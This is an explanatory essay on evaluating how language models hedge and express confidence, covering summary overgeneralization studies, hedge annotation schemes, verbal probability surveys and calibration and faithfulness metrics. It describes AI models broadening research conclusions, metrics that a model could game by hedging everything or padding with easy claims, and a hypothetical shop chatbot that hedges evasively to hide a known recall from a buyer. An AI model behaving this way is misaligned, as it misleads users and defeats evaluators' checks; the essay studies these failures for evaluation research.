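A summary can overstate research without dropping a single hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, for a total of 4,900 summaries. They looked for three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion:

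- It applies a result to a whole category instead of the people in the study, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It changes the past tense to the present. For example, coffee "did not result in" more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat in a study, but in the summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

Two researchers labelled a text's conclusion as broad if the text contained at least one of these, and as narrow otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95.

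Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had broad ones. The table shows how many of these the newer models changed when asked only for a summary. The last column shows the results when they were also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Narrow made broad (of 80) | Broad made narrow (of 20) | Narrow made broad, with the accuracy instruction (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
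| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

The raw counts in the first two columns exaggerate the bias, because there were four times as many narrow conclusions as broad ones. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the narrow conclusions and narrowed 15% of the broad ones, which is still a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%, so its errors had no clear direction.

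Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same full articles for other experts. They describe the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely to contain broad conclusions, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, that ratio would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share.

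A broader conclusion may still be true. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how closely summaries follow the original text and did not judge whether the evidence would have supported a broader claim. Some of the changes they counted seem minor, such as a shift from "was frequent" to "is common". The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

A hedge detector would miss many of these changes, because the broadened claims often contained words such as "suggests" and "may". One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for certain patients. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary, the findings "suggest" that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet, particularly for men. The summary added a hedge cue but turned a finding into advice. An evaluator who only counted hedges would conclude that the summary was more cautious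 than the abstract.

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse, while telling them to preserve hedges helped in the study by Du and colleagues. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so their results aren't directly comparable. One plausible explanation is that models can more easily follow an instruction that names the specific error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses such an instruction in its prompt for summaries of science for the general public, telling the model to write "the authors suggest" instead of "the study proves", and "may be associated with" instead of "causes".

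In the second pair of phrases, replacing "may be associated with" with "causes" makes two errors, because it removes the hedge and turns a correlation into a cause. A model could avoid "causes" and still make one of these errors. It could write "is associated with", which drops the authors' doubt, or "may cause", which keeps the doubt but makes a causal claim the authors never made.

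## How strong a hedge is

A summary that changes "may cause" to "probably causes" still contains a hedge, but it makes a stronger claim. An evaluator who checks only whether a hedge is present will miss the change. Comparing a model's wording with its internal confidence is harder still, because it requires matching words to a number.

### Schemes with one, three and five levels

BioScope has a single level of speculation, so its annotators gave "raises the question of" and "likely" the same label, although a doctor might act on them differently. But this avoids asking annotators for distinctions they can't make reliably, such as the one between high and low speculation in the study by Light and colleagues.

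The Genia Event corpus labels events as certain, probable or doubtful. Vincze and colleagues explain that "probable" is for events whose existence nobody can state for certain, as when evidence "strongly implicates" a protein in the regulation of a gene. "Doubtful" is for events that are under investigation or part of a hypothesis, as when researchers "investigated if" a virus made cells release certain proteins. "Doubtful" marks a question as open and isn't simply a weaker grade of "probable", since the researchers may have strongly expected the answer to be yes.

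*Enriching a biomedical event corpus with meta-knowledge annotation* describes a later relabelling of Genia events with three ordered levels of certainty. Only 6.0% of the events were at the middle level and 2.1% at the lowest. A random test set of 1,000 events would contain about 21 from the lowest level, so finer grades require much more labelled text.

In 1994, Carol Friedman and colleagues described a program that extracted findings from radiology reports. Kilicoglu and Bergler note that it assigned each finding one of five levels of certainty. *Characterizing and Quantifying Diagnostic (Un)Certainty in Medical Reports Through Natural Language Processing*, by Isenegger, Dong and colleagues, lists the levels as "no", "low certainty", "moderate certainty", "high certainty" and "cannot evaluate". Only three of these are degrees of certainty, since "no" presumably denies the finding and "cannot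 evaluate" makes no claim about it. Isenegger and colleagues object that it isn't clear what numbers the levels correspond to.

A more recent system, which *Automated Detection of Cancer-Suspicious Findings in Japanese Radiology Reports* builds on, uses the levels "definite", "likely", "may represent", "unlikely" and "denial". These run from presence to absence, so they measure how likely the finding is, not how sure the doctor is. A doctor who calls pneumonia "unlikely" may give it a 10% chance and so be 90% sure that the patient doesn't have it, which would be near the top of a scale of certainty.

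This difference can produce strange answers from a chatbot. Eikema and colleagues trained models to choose hedges from a table in which "unlikely" stands for a confidence between 0.2 and 0.3. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, one of these models replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. The hedge may match the model's low confidence, but a person that unsure of a name would normally say they didn't know.

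Two scales can also use the same numbers differently. Isenegger and colleagues used a list of 254 words and phrases to grade 20,238 radiology teaching cases from 0 (definitive) to 5 (most uncertain) by two methods. One method counted the sentences that contained a listed expression. The other counted the expressions themselves and gave rarer ones more weight. The two grades matched in only 2,705 cases, or 13%. Given how often each method assigned each grade, chance would produce about 3,820 matches, so kappa is −0.07. The median grade was 4 by the sentence method and 3 by the word method, because the researchers set the cut-offs differently. The methods may still put the cases in a similar order, but a grade of 4 means little to someone who doesn't know which method produced it.

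### How much of the certainty comes from hedge words

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) treated certainty as a continuous quantity. Their annotators used a six-point scale to rate how certain scientific findings from news articles and abstracts sounded. At least two people rated each of the 1,000 findings in the first batch, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67.

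The correlation between the number of hedges in a finding and its perceived certainty had a magnitude of 0.55, so a straight-line relationship explains 30% of the variation in perceived certainty (0.55 squared). Hedges couldn't have explained all of the remaining 70%, because some of it was disagreement between annotators. If the reliability of one person's rating is roughly 0.67, the average of two ratings has a reliability of about 0.80, and hedge counts would explain a little under 40% of the variation that readers agreed on.

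One reason for the modest figure is that some doubtful sentences contain no listed hedge. One example from Pei and Jurgens is "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". Hedges also differ in their effect. Pei and Jurgens labelled six aspects of a finding that could be certain or uncertain, including its numbers, the extent of an effect and the probability that something is true. Doubt about probability sharply lowered the overall rating, while doubt about a number or an extent lowered it slightly. An evaluator who counts "approximately 250 people" and "possibly cures cancer" as one hedge each will therefore overstate the doubt in the first.

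Pei and Jurgens also trained programs to predict the ratings. A program that used only the frequency of each hedge word had almost no correlation with people's ratings (−0.02). The number of hedges alone did much better, so hedge words do carry some information. But the program had to learn a separate weight for each word, probably from too few examples, and Pei and Jurgens point out that many findings contained no hedges. A program that used every word in the sentence reached a correlation of 0.55, and SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, reached 0.63. On a purely random sample of findings, SciBERT's correlation was 0.57, so it explained about a third of the variation in ratings.

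Pei and Jurgens used their best version of SciBERT to compare how certain 6,586 findings sounded in abstracts and in news reports. The model rated the news versions as slightly less certain, although earlier studies had found that journalists remove hedges. The researchers suggest that journalists replace exact figures with words like "roughly". That may be right, but a small difference could also appear if the model rates journalistic style as less certain than academic style.

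### What number people hear in "likely"

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the problem of turning such words into numbers in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had written that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was surprised that an official who read the report had understood them to be much lower. He then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed fixed meanings for such words, with "probable" standing for 75%, give or take about 12 points.

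Psychologists have since asked many groups of people to put numbers on these words. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated an average for each of 35 expressions. The table shows the four averages given as exact figures in the paper. The last column is calculated from the standard error and the number of studies, assuming each study counted about equally.

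| Expression | Studies | Average | Standard error | Approximate standard deviation between studies' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 5 | 7.2% | 3.6 | 8 points |
| Perhaps | 4 | 50.1% | 3.6 | 7 points |
| Reasonably possible | 4 | 62.2% | 2.0 | 4 points |
| Definite | 4 | 94.8% | 2.3 | 5 points |

The standard error measures how precisely the studies estimate the average, so it is a poor guide to how much two readers differ. Individual readers differ much more than group averages do. In a 1989 study that Vogel and colleagues cite, the probabilities people assigned to "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

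Eikema and colleagues used the averages to divide the whole scale into ranges, with "possible" covering 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70, "quite likely" 0.70 to 0.80 and "very likely" 0.80 to 0.90. A table like this is convenient for training a model, because every level of confidence has exactly one hedge. But the ranges don't cover every reader's interpretation, such as that of someone who takes "likely" to mean 90%.

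For 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The six exceptions include "remote", "reasonable assurance" and "reasonably possible", which are accounting and auditing terms. Auditors took part in some of the studies, and they may well agree on these terms because their profession defines them. However, each of the six appeared in only four studies, so the statistical test had little chance of detecting a difference. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a separate review, found five terms that both laypeople and healthcare professionals interpreted reliably.

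People are more consistent than these differences suggest. According to the research that Vogel and colleagues review, each person uses the words consistently, and people largely agree on how to rank them. British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions similarly but gave them considerably different numbers. The people in these studies weren't typical chatbot users. Eleven of the 21 studies asked students, and only one asked patients.

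### Context and base rates

About half of the studies in the meta-analysis presented the words in a neutral context, and seven used a medical one. Vogel and colleagues warn that context affects the numbers people assign to the words, so an average over all the studies may not suit any particular use.

One source of these effects is the base rate, which is how common the event is in general. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that they "probably" have an illness, and the patient treats this as evidence that multiplies the odds by four. If half of all people with these symptoms have the illness, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the patient concludes that the chance is 80%. If only 5% have it, the odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, and the chance is about 17%.

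This calculation gives what the patient believes after hearing the doctor, not how sure the doctor sounded. A survey can ask about either, but people may mix them up. De Marneffe and colleagues asked readers about the events themselves, and the readers gave "expected to" different strengths for a computer launch and a brewer's market share. An evaluator who wants to measure expressed confidence should tell raters to judge only the wording, and preferably use statements whose truth the raters can't guess.

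### From rated sentences to a mapper

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* describes the largest attempt in this group to collect such ratings for chatbot-style answers. The researchers gave four language models 200 factual questions with their correct answers and had them write each answer in many ways at five levels of confidence, from "There's no doubt" to a refusal. The researchers then sampled 10,000 of these sentences, and five people on Mechanical Turk rated each one from 0 (very uncertain) to 100 (very confident). They told the raters to ignore whether the answer was correct.

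The researchers then removed ratings that they considered careless:

1. They rejected all of a person's ratings if these differed too much from experts' ratings on five check sentences.
2. They identified reliable raters as those who consistently gave refusals a score of 0, as instructed.
3. For each of the five levels, they calculated the average and standard deviation of the reliable raters' scores.
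4. They discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average for its level.
5. They kept the sentences that still had at least three ratings, and averaged those ratings.

The fourth step left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, or about 26%. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 32% of them are more than one standard deviation from the average even if every reader is careful. Removing those cuts the standard deviation almost in half, so the remaining ratings make readers look much more alike than they are.

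The final set has 1,622 sentences, of which 988 are at the moderate level and only 64 at the high level. The filter also tends to keep sentences that readers interpreted as intended. If a language model wrote a sentence to sound moderately confident but all five readers heard strong doubt, their ratings would probably fall outside the limits and the filter would remove the sentence.

The survey's instructions may have influenced the scores too, because they included an example that gave "I believe" a 60 and "It might have been" a 30. The researchers say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and that predicting a distribution may be better than predicting an average.

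Five ratings of an unhedged sentence, which says that the first meeting between two people "happened in South Carolina", ranged from 70 to 85 and averaged about 78. A sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. Two examples prove little, but they suggest that evaluators shouldn't automatically treat a plain statement as 100% confident. Isenegger and colleagues make a similar point about neutral language in medical reports.

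The researchers used the ratings to build a mapper, a program that turns a sentence into a confidence score. A small language model called DistilRoBERTa converts the sentence into a list of numbers. The mapper multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the mapper to bring its scores closer to the ratings people gave. The training data included sentences with too few surviving ratings for the final set.

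The table compares the mapper with language models given written instructions. The typical error is the square root of the published mean squared error, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Reader | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Mapper trained on people's ratings | 7.1 |
| Mapper trained on the levels that language models had aimed for | 9.2 |
| GPT-5, asked only for a confidence score | 13.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked only for a confidence score | 13.9 |
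| GPT-5, asked to extract claims and score each one | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to extract claims and score each one | 19.6 |

The mapper is also far cheaper and faster, taking about a second compared with around ten minutes for the language models. But its smaller error doesn't prove that it is better than GPT-5 at interpreting hedges, because it was trained on similar sentences scored by the same group of raters. It could have learned this survey's conventions, such as the score of 60 for "I believe", which GPT-5 had to infer without that training. The mapper might lose much of its advantage on long answers or on hedges in other subjects.

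### Language models as readers of hedges

In that comparison, the instructions mattered more than the choice of model, since GPT-5-mini with the simple request did better than GPT-5 with the longer one. Part of the reason may be that the longer instructions, adapted from earlier work, call for a score of 1 for a refusal, while people in the survey were told to give it 0. The test set contains 11 sentences at the level meant for refusals. If GPT-5 followed its instructions on all of them, they could account for about 68 of its mean squared error of 278. Without them, its typical error would be about 14.5 points.

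The longer instructions also include an example in which "I think" scores 0.8. "I think" and "I believe" mean nearly the same thing, but a judge that follows this example will score answers that use either phrase about 20 points higher than a person who follows the survey's example. If a chatbot often uses these phrases, the choice of example could determine whether it looks overconfident.

Eikema and colleagues report a much better result for GPT-5, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the researchers' own labels on 100 answers. However, the answers came from a model they had trained to use the hedges in their table, and they used the same meta-analysis to label the answers. The test shows that GPT-5 can correctly rank a small set of standard phrases, but not how well it predicts how ordinary readers interpret less standard wording.

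A judge's own knowledge can also influence its scores. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites a 2024 study by Catarina Belem and colleagues as evidence that models' readings of hedges are highly sensitive to their prior beliefs. A judge may score "probably" as more confident in an answer that its own knowledge shows to be right than in a wrong answer. The chatbot's hedges would then seem to match the correctness of its answers more closely than they do.

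Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, found another error of this kind when they used one judge to score answers from 80 models. Small models often failed to follow instructions, either ignoring the requested format or leaving out any expression of uncertainty, and the judge tended to score such answers as highly uncertain. Many of these answers were also wrong, so the small models wrongly appeared to be good at signalling their mistakes.

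*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has three small models from different companies each score a sentence three times, then fits a beta distribution to the nine scores. This is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and for a given average it becomes narrower as *a* + *b* grows. For example, *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 give an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while *a* = 70 and *b* = 30 give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.05. The wider curve represents a phrase that readers interpret in different ways.

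Keeping a distribution of scores is better than keeping a single number, and an ensemble should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks. But the nine scores come from only three models, which may give similar scores to a phrase that human readers rate very differently. The ensemble's correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings also isn't a fully independent test, because the models' instructions included averages and standard deviations for hedge cues from the same collection of human ratings. Most of the unusual ratings had already been removed from that collection, so those standard deviations may have been too small.

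To build a dictionary of hedges, the same researchers put each hedge into statements that nobody can check, such as "There is a correlation between X and Y". This limits how much the judges' own knowledge affects their judgments. Base rates can still have some influence, since one statement is that it will rain tomorrow.

### If "probably" means anything from 55% to 85%

Suppose a chatbot says that an antibiotic is "probably" the cause of a rash, and readers interpret "probably" as a probability anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85. This range is an assumption, but it is narrower than the one for "likely" in the 1989 study. An evaluator could use the midpoint, 0.70, as the expressed confidence and subtract the model's internal confidence. The table shows the difference for five levels of internal confidence. A plus sign means the wording is too confident.

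| Internal confidence | Gap using 0.70 | Gap across readers | How the wording sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | +0.30 | +0.15 to +0.45 | too confident to every reader |
| 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.05 to +0.25 | depends on the reader |
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.15 to +0.15 | depends on the reader |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.25 to +0.05 | depends on the reader |
| 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.05 | too cautious to every reader |

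If we score the hedge by the midpoint of the range, a model with an internal confidence of 0.70 appears to have no error. But if readers' interpretations are spread evenly over the range, they differ from the model's confidence by 0.075 on average. No internal confidence would bring that average to zero, because readers interpret the same word differently.

The value an evaluator assigns to a hedge can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A uses "probably" when its internal confidence is 0.60, and model B uses it at 0.80. If the evaluator sets "probably" at 0.65, the gap is 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so A looks better. If the evaluator sets it at 0.75, the gaps swap and B looks better. Both values are well inside the range, so the data don't support either ranking.

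Collecting more answers doesn't correct an error in the number assigned to "probably", because the error is the same in every answer and doesn't average out. After 10,000 uses of the word, the evaluator's estimate of the model's average confidence is very precise but still contains that error. Reporting the estimate to two decimal places can therefore make it look much more exact than the evidence behind it.

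With a range, the evaluator can still reach firm conclusions about the clear cases. A model that says "probably" at 0.40 sounds too confident whichever number in the range the evaluator uses. At 0.60 or 0.80, whether it sounds too confident or too cautious depends on the reader. Almost any wording would pass if the range were very wide, so the range should come from ratings by people like the model's users, without discarding raters who merely disagree with the average.

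An evaluator who doesn't need the size of the gap between a model's wording and its confidence can instead check whether the model uses stronger words for claims it is surer of. People agree much more on the order of hedges than on the numbers they stand for, so this test depends less on the choice of scale. But it misses a model that consistently exaggerates. For example, a model that says "almost certainly" when it is 60% confident and "probably" when it is 30% confident has its hedges in the right order but sounds too confident both times.

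## What makes a hedge appropriate

To call a hedge too strong or too weak, an evaluator needs a standard for how strong it should have been. The older corpora record how writers hedged but not whether they should have, so an evaluator of chatbots has to supply that standard.

### Truth, confidence and evidence

Suppose a user uploads an inspection report, asks whether a bridge is safe, and gets the answer "It's probably safe". An evaluator could compare "probably" with any of three things:

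- the truth: do the claims that the chatbot calls probable turn out true about as often as the word suggests?
- the model's internal confidence: is the chatbot about as sure of this claim as it sounds?
- the evidence available to the model: does the report make it probable that the bridge is safe?

These standards can give different results. If a report describes deep cracks in a bridge, but the model misreads it and is 70% sure that the bridge is safe, "probably" matches the model's confidence but not the evidence. Whether the bridge stands or falls doesn't show whether "probably" was the right word, because the truth standard applies only to sets of claims.

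The evidence standard is closest to the older research, since Light and colleagues called a claim speculative if it went beyond the work presented. It works best when the evaluator can see the evidence. When a model makes a claim from memory, the evidence is an enormous amount of training text that nobody can assess.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes answers that separate the two kinds of claim. They report what a supplied text says and also give what the model knows, marked "as far as I know". An evaluator can check the first part against the text. For the second part, the researchers fell back on the truth standard. When a Qwen model wrote "I am confident" or similar, the remembered claim was right 80% of the time, compared with 28% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly".

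Another way to apply the evidence standard is to keep the evidence fixed and change something irrelevant. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study that found models were less likely to explain probabilities when users expressed anxiety. A user's anxiety may justify gentler phrasing, but it doesn't change how likely the bridge is to collapse.

### Scoring hedges against the truth

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and says "probably" every time. If readers take "probably" to mean a 70% chance, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help them tell the 30 false claims from the 70 true ones.

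A second model makes the same claims but uses two kinds of wording. For 50 claims, readers take the wording to mean a 0.95 probability of being true, and 48 are true. For the other 50, they take it to mean 0.45, and 22 are true. The second model is much more useful than the first because the user can rely on the first group of claims and check the second. But it is slightly worse calibrated. The shares of true claims are 0.96 and 0.44, so its wording is off by 0.01 in each group, while the first model's wording isn't off at all.

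*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, on several standard measures of calibration, a forecaster who always reports the average of her forecasts does at least as well as one who reports each forecast truthfully, whatever the outcomes. For example, if half her forecasts are 0.95 and half are 0.45, she does at least as well by saying "probably" every time, which readers take to mean 0.70.

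The Brier score doesn't have this weakness. It is the average squared difference between the expressed confidence and the outcome (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better.

Brier score = average of (expressed confidence − outcome)²

For "probably" on everything, it is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) / 100 = 0.21.

For the two kinds of wording, it is (48 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.95² + 22 × 0.55² + 28 × 0.45²) / 100, or about 0.14.

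The second model does better because it separates true claims from false ones. A model that uses one well-calibrated hedge for every claim gets a score equal to the share of true claims times the share of false ones, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In each of the second model's groups, the share of true claims differs from the overall 0.70 by 0.26, which lowers its score by 0.26², or 0.068. Its small calibration errors add only 0.0001.

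A model also can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If it gives a claim a 60% chance and states a confidence of *q*, its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*². This is 0.24 at *q* = 0.6, 0.25 at 0.7 and 0.40 at 1.

A model can still improve its score by choosing easier claims. Suppose the model that always says "probably" adds 100 obvious truths, such as "Vienna is in Austria", in wording that readers take to mean a probability of 0.95. Its score improves from 0.21 to about 0.11, which is better than the second model's 0.14, even though the model is no better at hedging the original claims. Evaluators should therefore compare models on the same claims.

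Researchers can also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The model that always says "probably" scores 0.5, the same as guessing, while the model with two kinds of wording scores 0.81.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* uses a simulation to show how much discrimination matters. The simulated model is well calibrated, gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers would mean withholding 52% of its correct answers.

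Simple hedge counts are even easier to game. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) audits models for contested claims presented as settled facts. It assumes that a well-calibrated model hedges on contested topics at least 67% of the time, and tests whether more than 33% of responses contain no hedging markers. A model that put "perhaps" in every answer would pass this audit, although the same set of tests also covers settled topics, which could expose it. The 67% figure isn't based on the truth of the claims, the model's confidence or the evidence.

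### Scoring hedges against internal confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed the measure of faithfulness that most later studies use or adapt. Suppose someone asks a model where a treaty was signed. The measure works like this:

1. The model answers, "It was probably Vienna."
2. A judge model estimates how likely the claim sounds from the wording alone. Suppose it gives "probably" 0.7, as readers do.
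3. The evaluator asks the model the same question ten more times. (Yona and colleagues used 20.)
4. Four of the ten answers name another city and so contradict the claim. Internal confidence is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.
5. The gap between expressed and internal confidence is 0.1, so faithfulness is 0.9.

For an answer with several claims, the formula averages the gaps:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

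If the model had said "It was Vienna" and the judge had read this as 1.0, the gap would be 0.4 and faithfulness 0.6. "Possibly", read as 0.5, would score 0.9, the same as "probably", because the formula penalizes too much and too little caution equally.

Yona and colleagues count contradictions because a model may give the same answer in more or less detail. "Austria" doesn't contradict "Vienna", so it doesn't lower the measured confidence. They ignore hedges in the repeated answers, so "possibly Paris" contradicts "Vienna" just as "Paris" does.

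Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the model's true rate of agreement with a claim. If four of them contradict the claim, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.83, so a gap of 0.1 on one claim means little. Averaging over many claims doesn't fully solve this, because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, so random errors don't cancel out. If a model's true confidence is 0.6 and its wording expresses exactly that, estimates from 20 answers will still be off by about 0.09 on average, and the model's faithfulness will appear to be about 0.91 instead of 1.

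A plain average over answers also favours models that rarely have low confidence. If a model has a confidence of 1.0 in 90 answers and 0.3 in the other ten, and hedges none of them, its average faithfulness is 0.93, even though it should have hedged the other ten.

Yona and colleagues therefore also sort answers into ten bands by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the bands. This gives the rare unsure answers as much weight as the common confident ones. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.95 in the top band and 0.05 in the bottom one, and averages 0.5 across all ten.

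Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but some wording of this kind scores higher. If a model says "possibly" every time and the judge rates this as 0.5, the average gap across the bands is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Saying "probably" every time gives 0.71. The highest of the 40 scores they report for real models is 0.70, so a model could have outscored them all by using the same hedge every time. They also plotted wording against confidence for two of the best combinations of model and prompt, and found only a weak correlation. Such a plot would reveal a constant hedge, so evaluators should report the correlation as well as the score.

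*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) corrects another problem, the scoring of empty confidence bands. Suppose a model's confidence is always between 0.6 and 1.0 and its wording matches that confidence perfectly. If each of the six empty bands counts as 0.5, the model scores only 0.70. The revised metric averages only over the model's range of confidence, which raises the score to 1.

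The revision also raises the scores of models that hedge everything. If this model said "very likely" every time and the judge scored that as 0.8, the average gap across the model's range would be only 0.1, for a score of about 0.90. An evaluator should compare such a score with the one a model would get by using the best single hedge every time over the same range.

### Four difficult cases

The table applies the standards to a model that hedges everything, one that is sincerely overconfident, one that guesses correctly, and one that hedges to avoid stating an answer it knows.

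| Model | Truth | Internal confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everything | can be well calibrated, but doesn't separate true from false | fails, unless it is equally unsure of everything | fails wherever the evidence is strong |
| Sincerely overconfident | fails | passes | fails if its evidence is weak |
| Lucky guesser | right this time, but fails over many guesses | fails | fails |
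| Hedges to avoid answering | too cautious over many claims | fails, if its confidence was measured fairly | fails |

Hedging every claim can be appropriate if the model is equally unsure of all of them. But a constant level of confidence is often a habit of the model. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models rated their confidence in guesses about authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's ratings averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2. Across all six models, the ratings were a much better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct.

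Yona and colleagues illustrate sincere overconfidence with a model that learned falsehoods from conspiracy channels. To be calibrated, the model would have to misreport its confidence by saying it was "really not sure" of something it never doubts. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* calls such confident errors "honest mistakes" and says the remedy is more knowledge.

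This model would still fail some tests of honesty. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt for rating honesty by whether a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answer. A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1 out of 5, while "I don't know" gets 3. These ratings help protect users, who may suffer as much from a sincere error as from a lie, but they don't show whether the model said what it believed.

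The lucky guesser has the opposite problem. Suppose the model answers, correctly and without hedging, that the treaty was signed in Vienna, but eight of its ten repeated answers name other cities. Its internal confidence is 0.2, so the gap between its stated and internal confidence is 0.8. A test for confident errors would miss this because the answer is correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), models differ in their overall score for epistemic honesty mainly because of how often they make false statements without qualification, which doesn't include lucky guesses.

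For the last case, suppose that whenever someone asks a shop's chatbot neutrally about a heater, it says that the heater was recalled. When a customer is about to buy the heater, the chatbot says that it "may have been recalled". This is hard to call false, but if readers take "may" to mean a probability of 0.5, it understates the model's confidence by half.

Whether a test detects this depends on how it measures confidence. *MetaFaith* repeats the question and counts each new answer as half consistent if it neither supports nor contradicts the original claim. If the customer's question gets 20 answers like "I couldn't say", the estimated confidence is 0.5. That matches "may" exactly, so the evasive chatbot gets a perfect score. Yona and colleagues leave out answers that decline the question, so a chatbot that refused outright wouldn't be scored at all.

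The separate neutral questions that Ren and colleagues use would avoid this. But their benchmark doesn't measure deception by withholding information, so it probably still wouldn't count the chatbot's answer as a lie.

### The argument from hedging to honesty

To conclude from a model's hedges that it is dishonest, an evaluator needs five premises:

1. Evaluators can find the hedge cues in an answer.
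2. They can tie each cue to the claim it covers, and to the model rather than someone it quotes.
3. They can place the wording on a scale of confidence.
4. They can measure the model's confidence in the claim independently of the wording.
5. A mismatch between the wording and the confidence is dishonest.

The older research partly supports the first three. Programs find cues well in familiar kinds of text, the scope and source of a hedge are harder to determine, and readers agree more on how to rank hedges than on what number to give each one. The research offers almost no help with measuring confidence or interpreting a mismatch, because the text it studied was written by people, and nobody had a separate measure of what they believed.

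### Can evaluators measure a model's confidence?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that language models have degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have them, the usual methods may not detect them. Those methods are asking the model to state its confidence as a number, repeating the question, and looking at the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

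One reply is to define confidence by behaviour. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This avoids the question of mental states, but it changes what a hedge means. A user who reads "probably Vienna" wants to know about the treaty, not the chatbot's next answer. Such a hedge helps the user only if answers the model repeats are more likely to be true.

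Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be a weak sign that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers for each question in a run. On multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. If we treat its rate of agreement as its confidence, its Brier score is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always expressing a confidence of 0.5. GPT-4.1 is an older model, but drawing more answers isn't an obvious solution for newer ones either. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that methods based on repeated answers did little better than chance on hard reasoning problems, and that more answers didn't close the gap with its own method.

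Most of these findings don't show that repetition is a bad measure of confidence, because a model that gives the same wrong city every time may be confident in that answer. But some of the evidence is harder to explain as sincere overconfidence.

Ding also changed the order of the multiple-choice options and found that part of the agreement between a model's answers came from the options' positions. A model that tends to choose option B can give consistent answers even when its confidence is low.

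Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, turned a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Reasoning may make a model more confident in its errors, or it may only narrow the range of answers it produces, and agreement alone can't show which. At the least, an evaluator should repeat the question in the same mode that produced the original answer.

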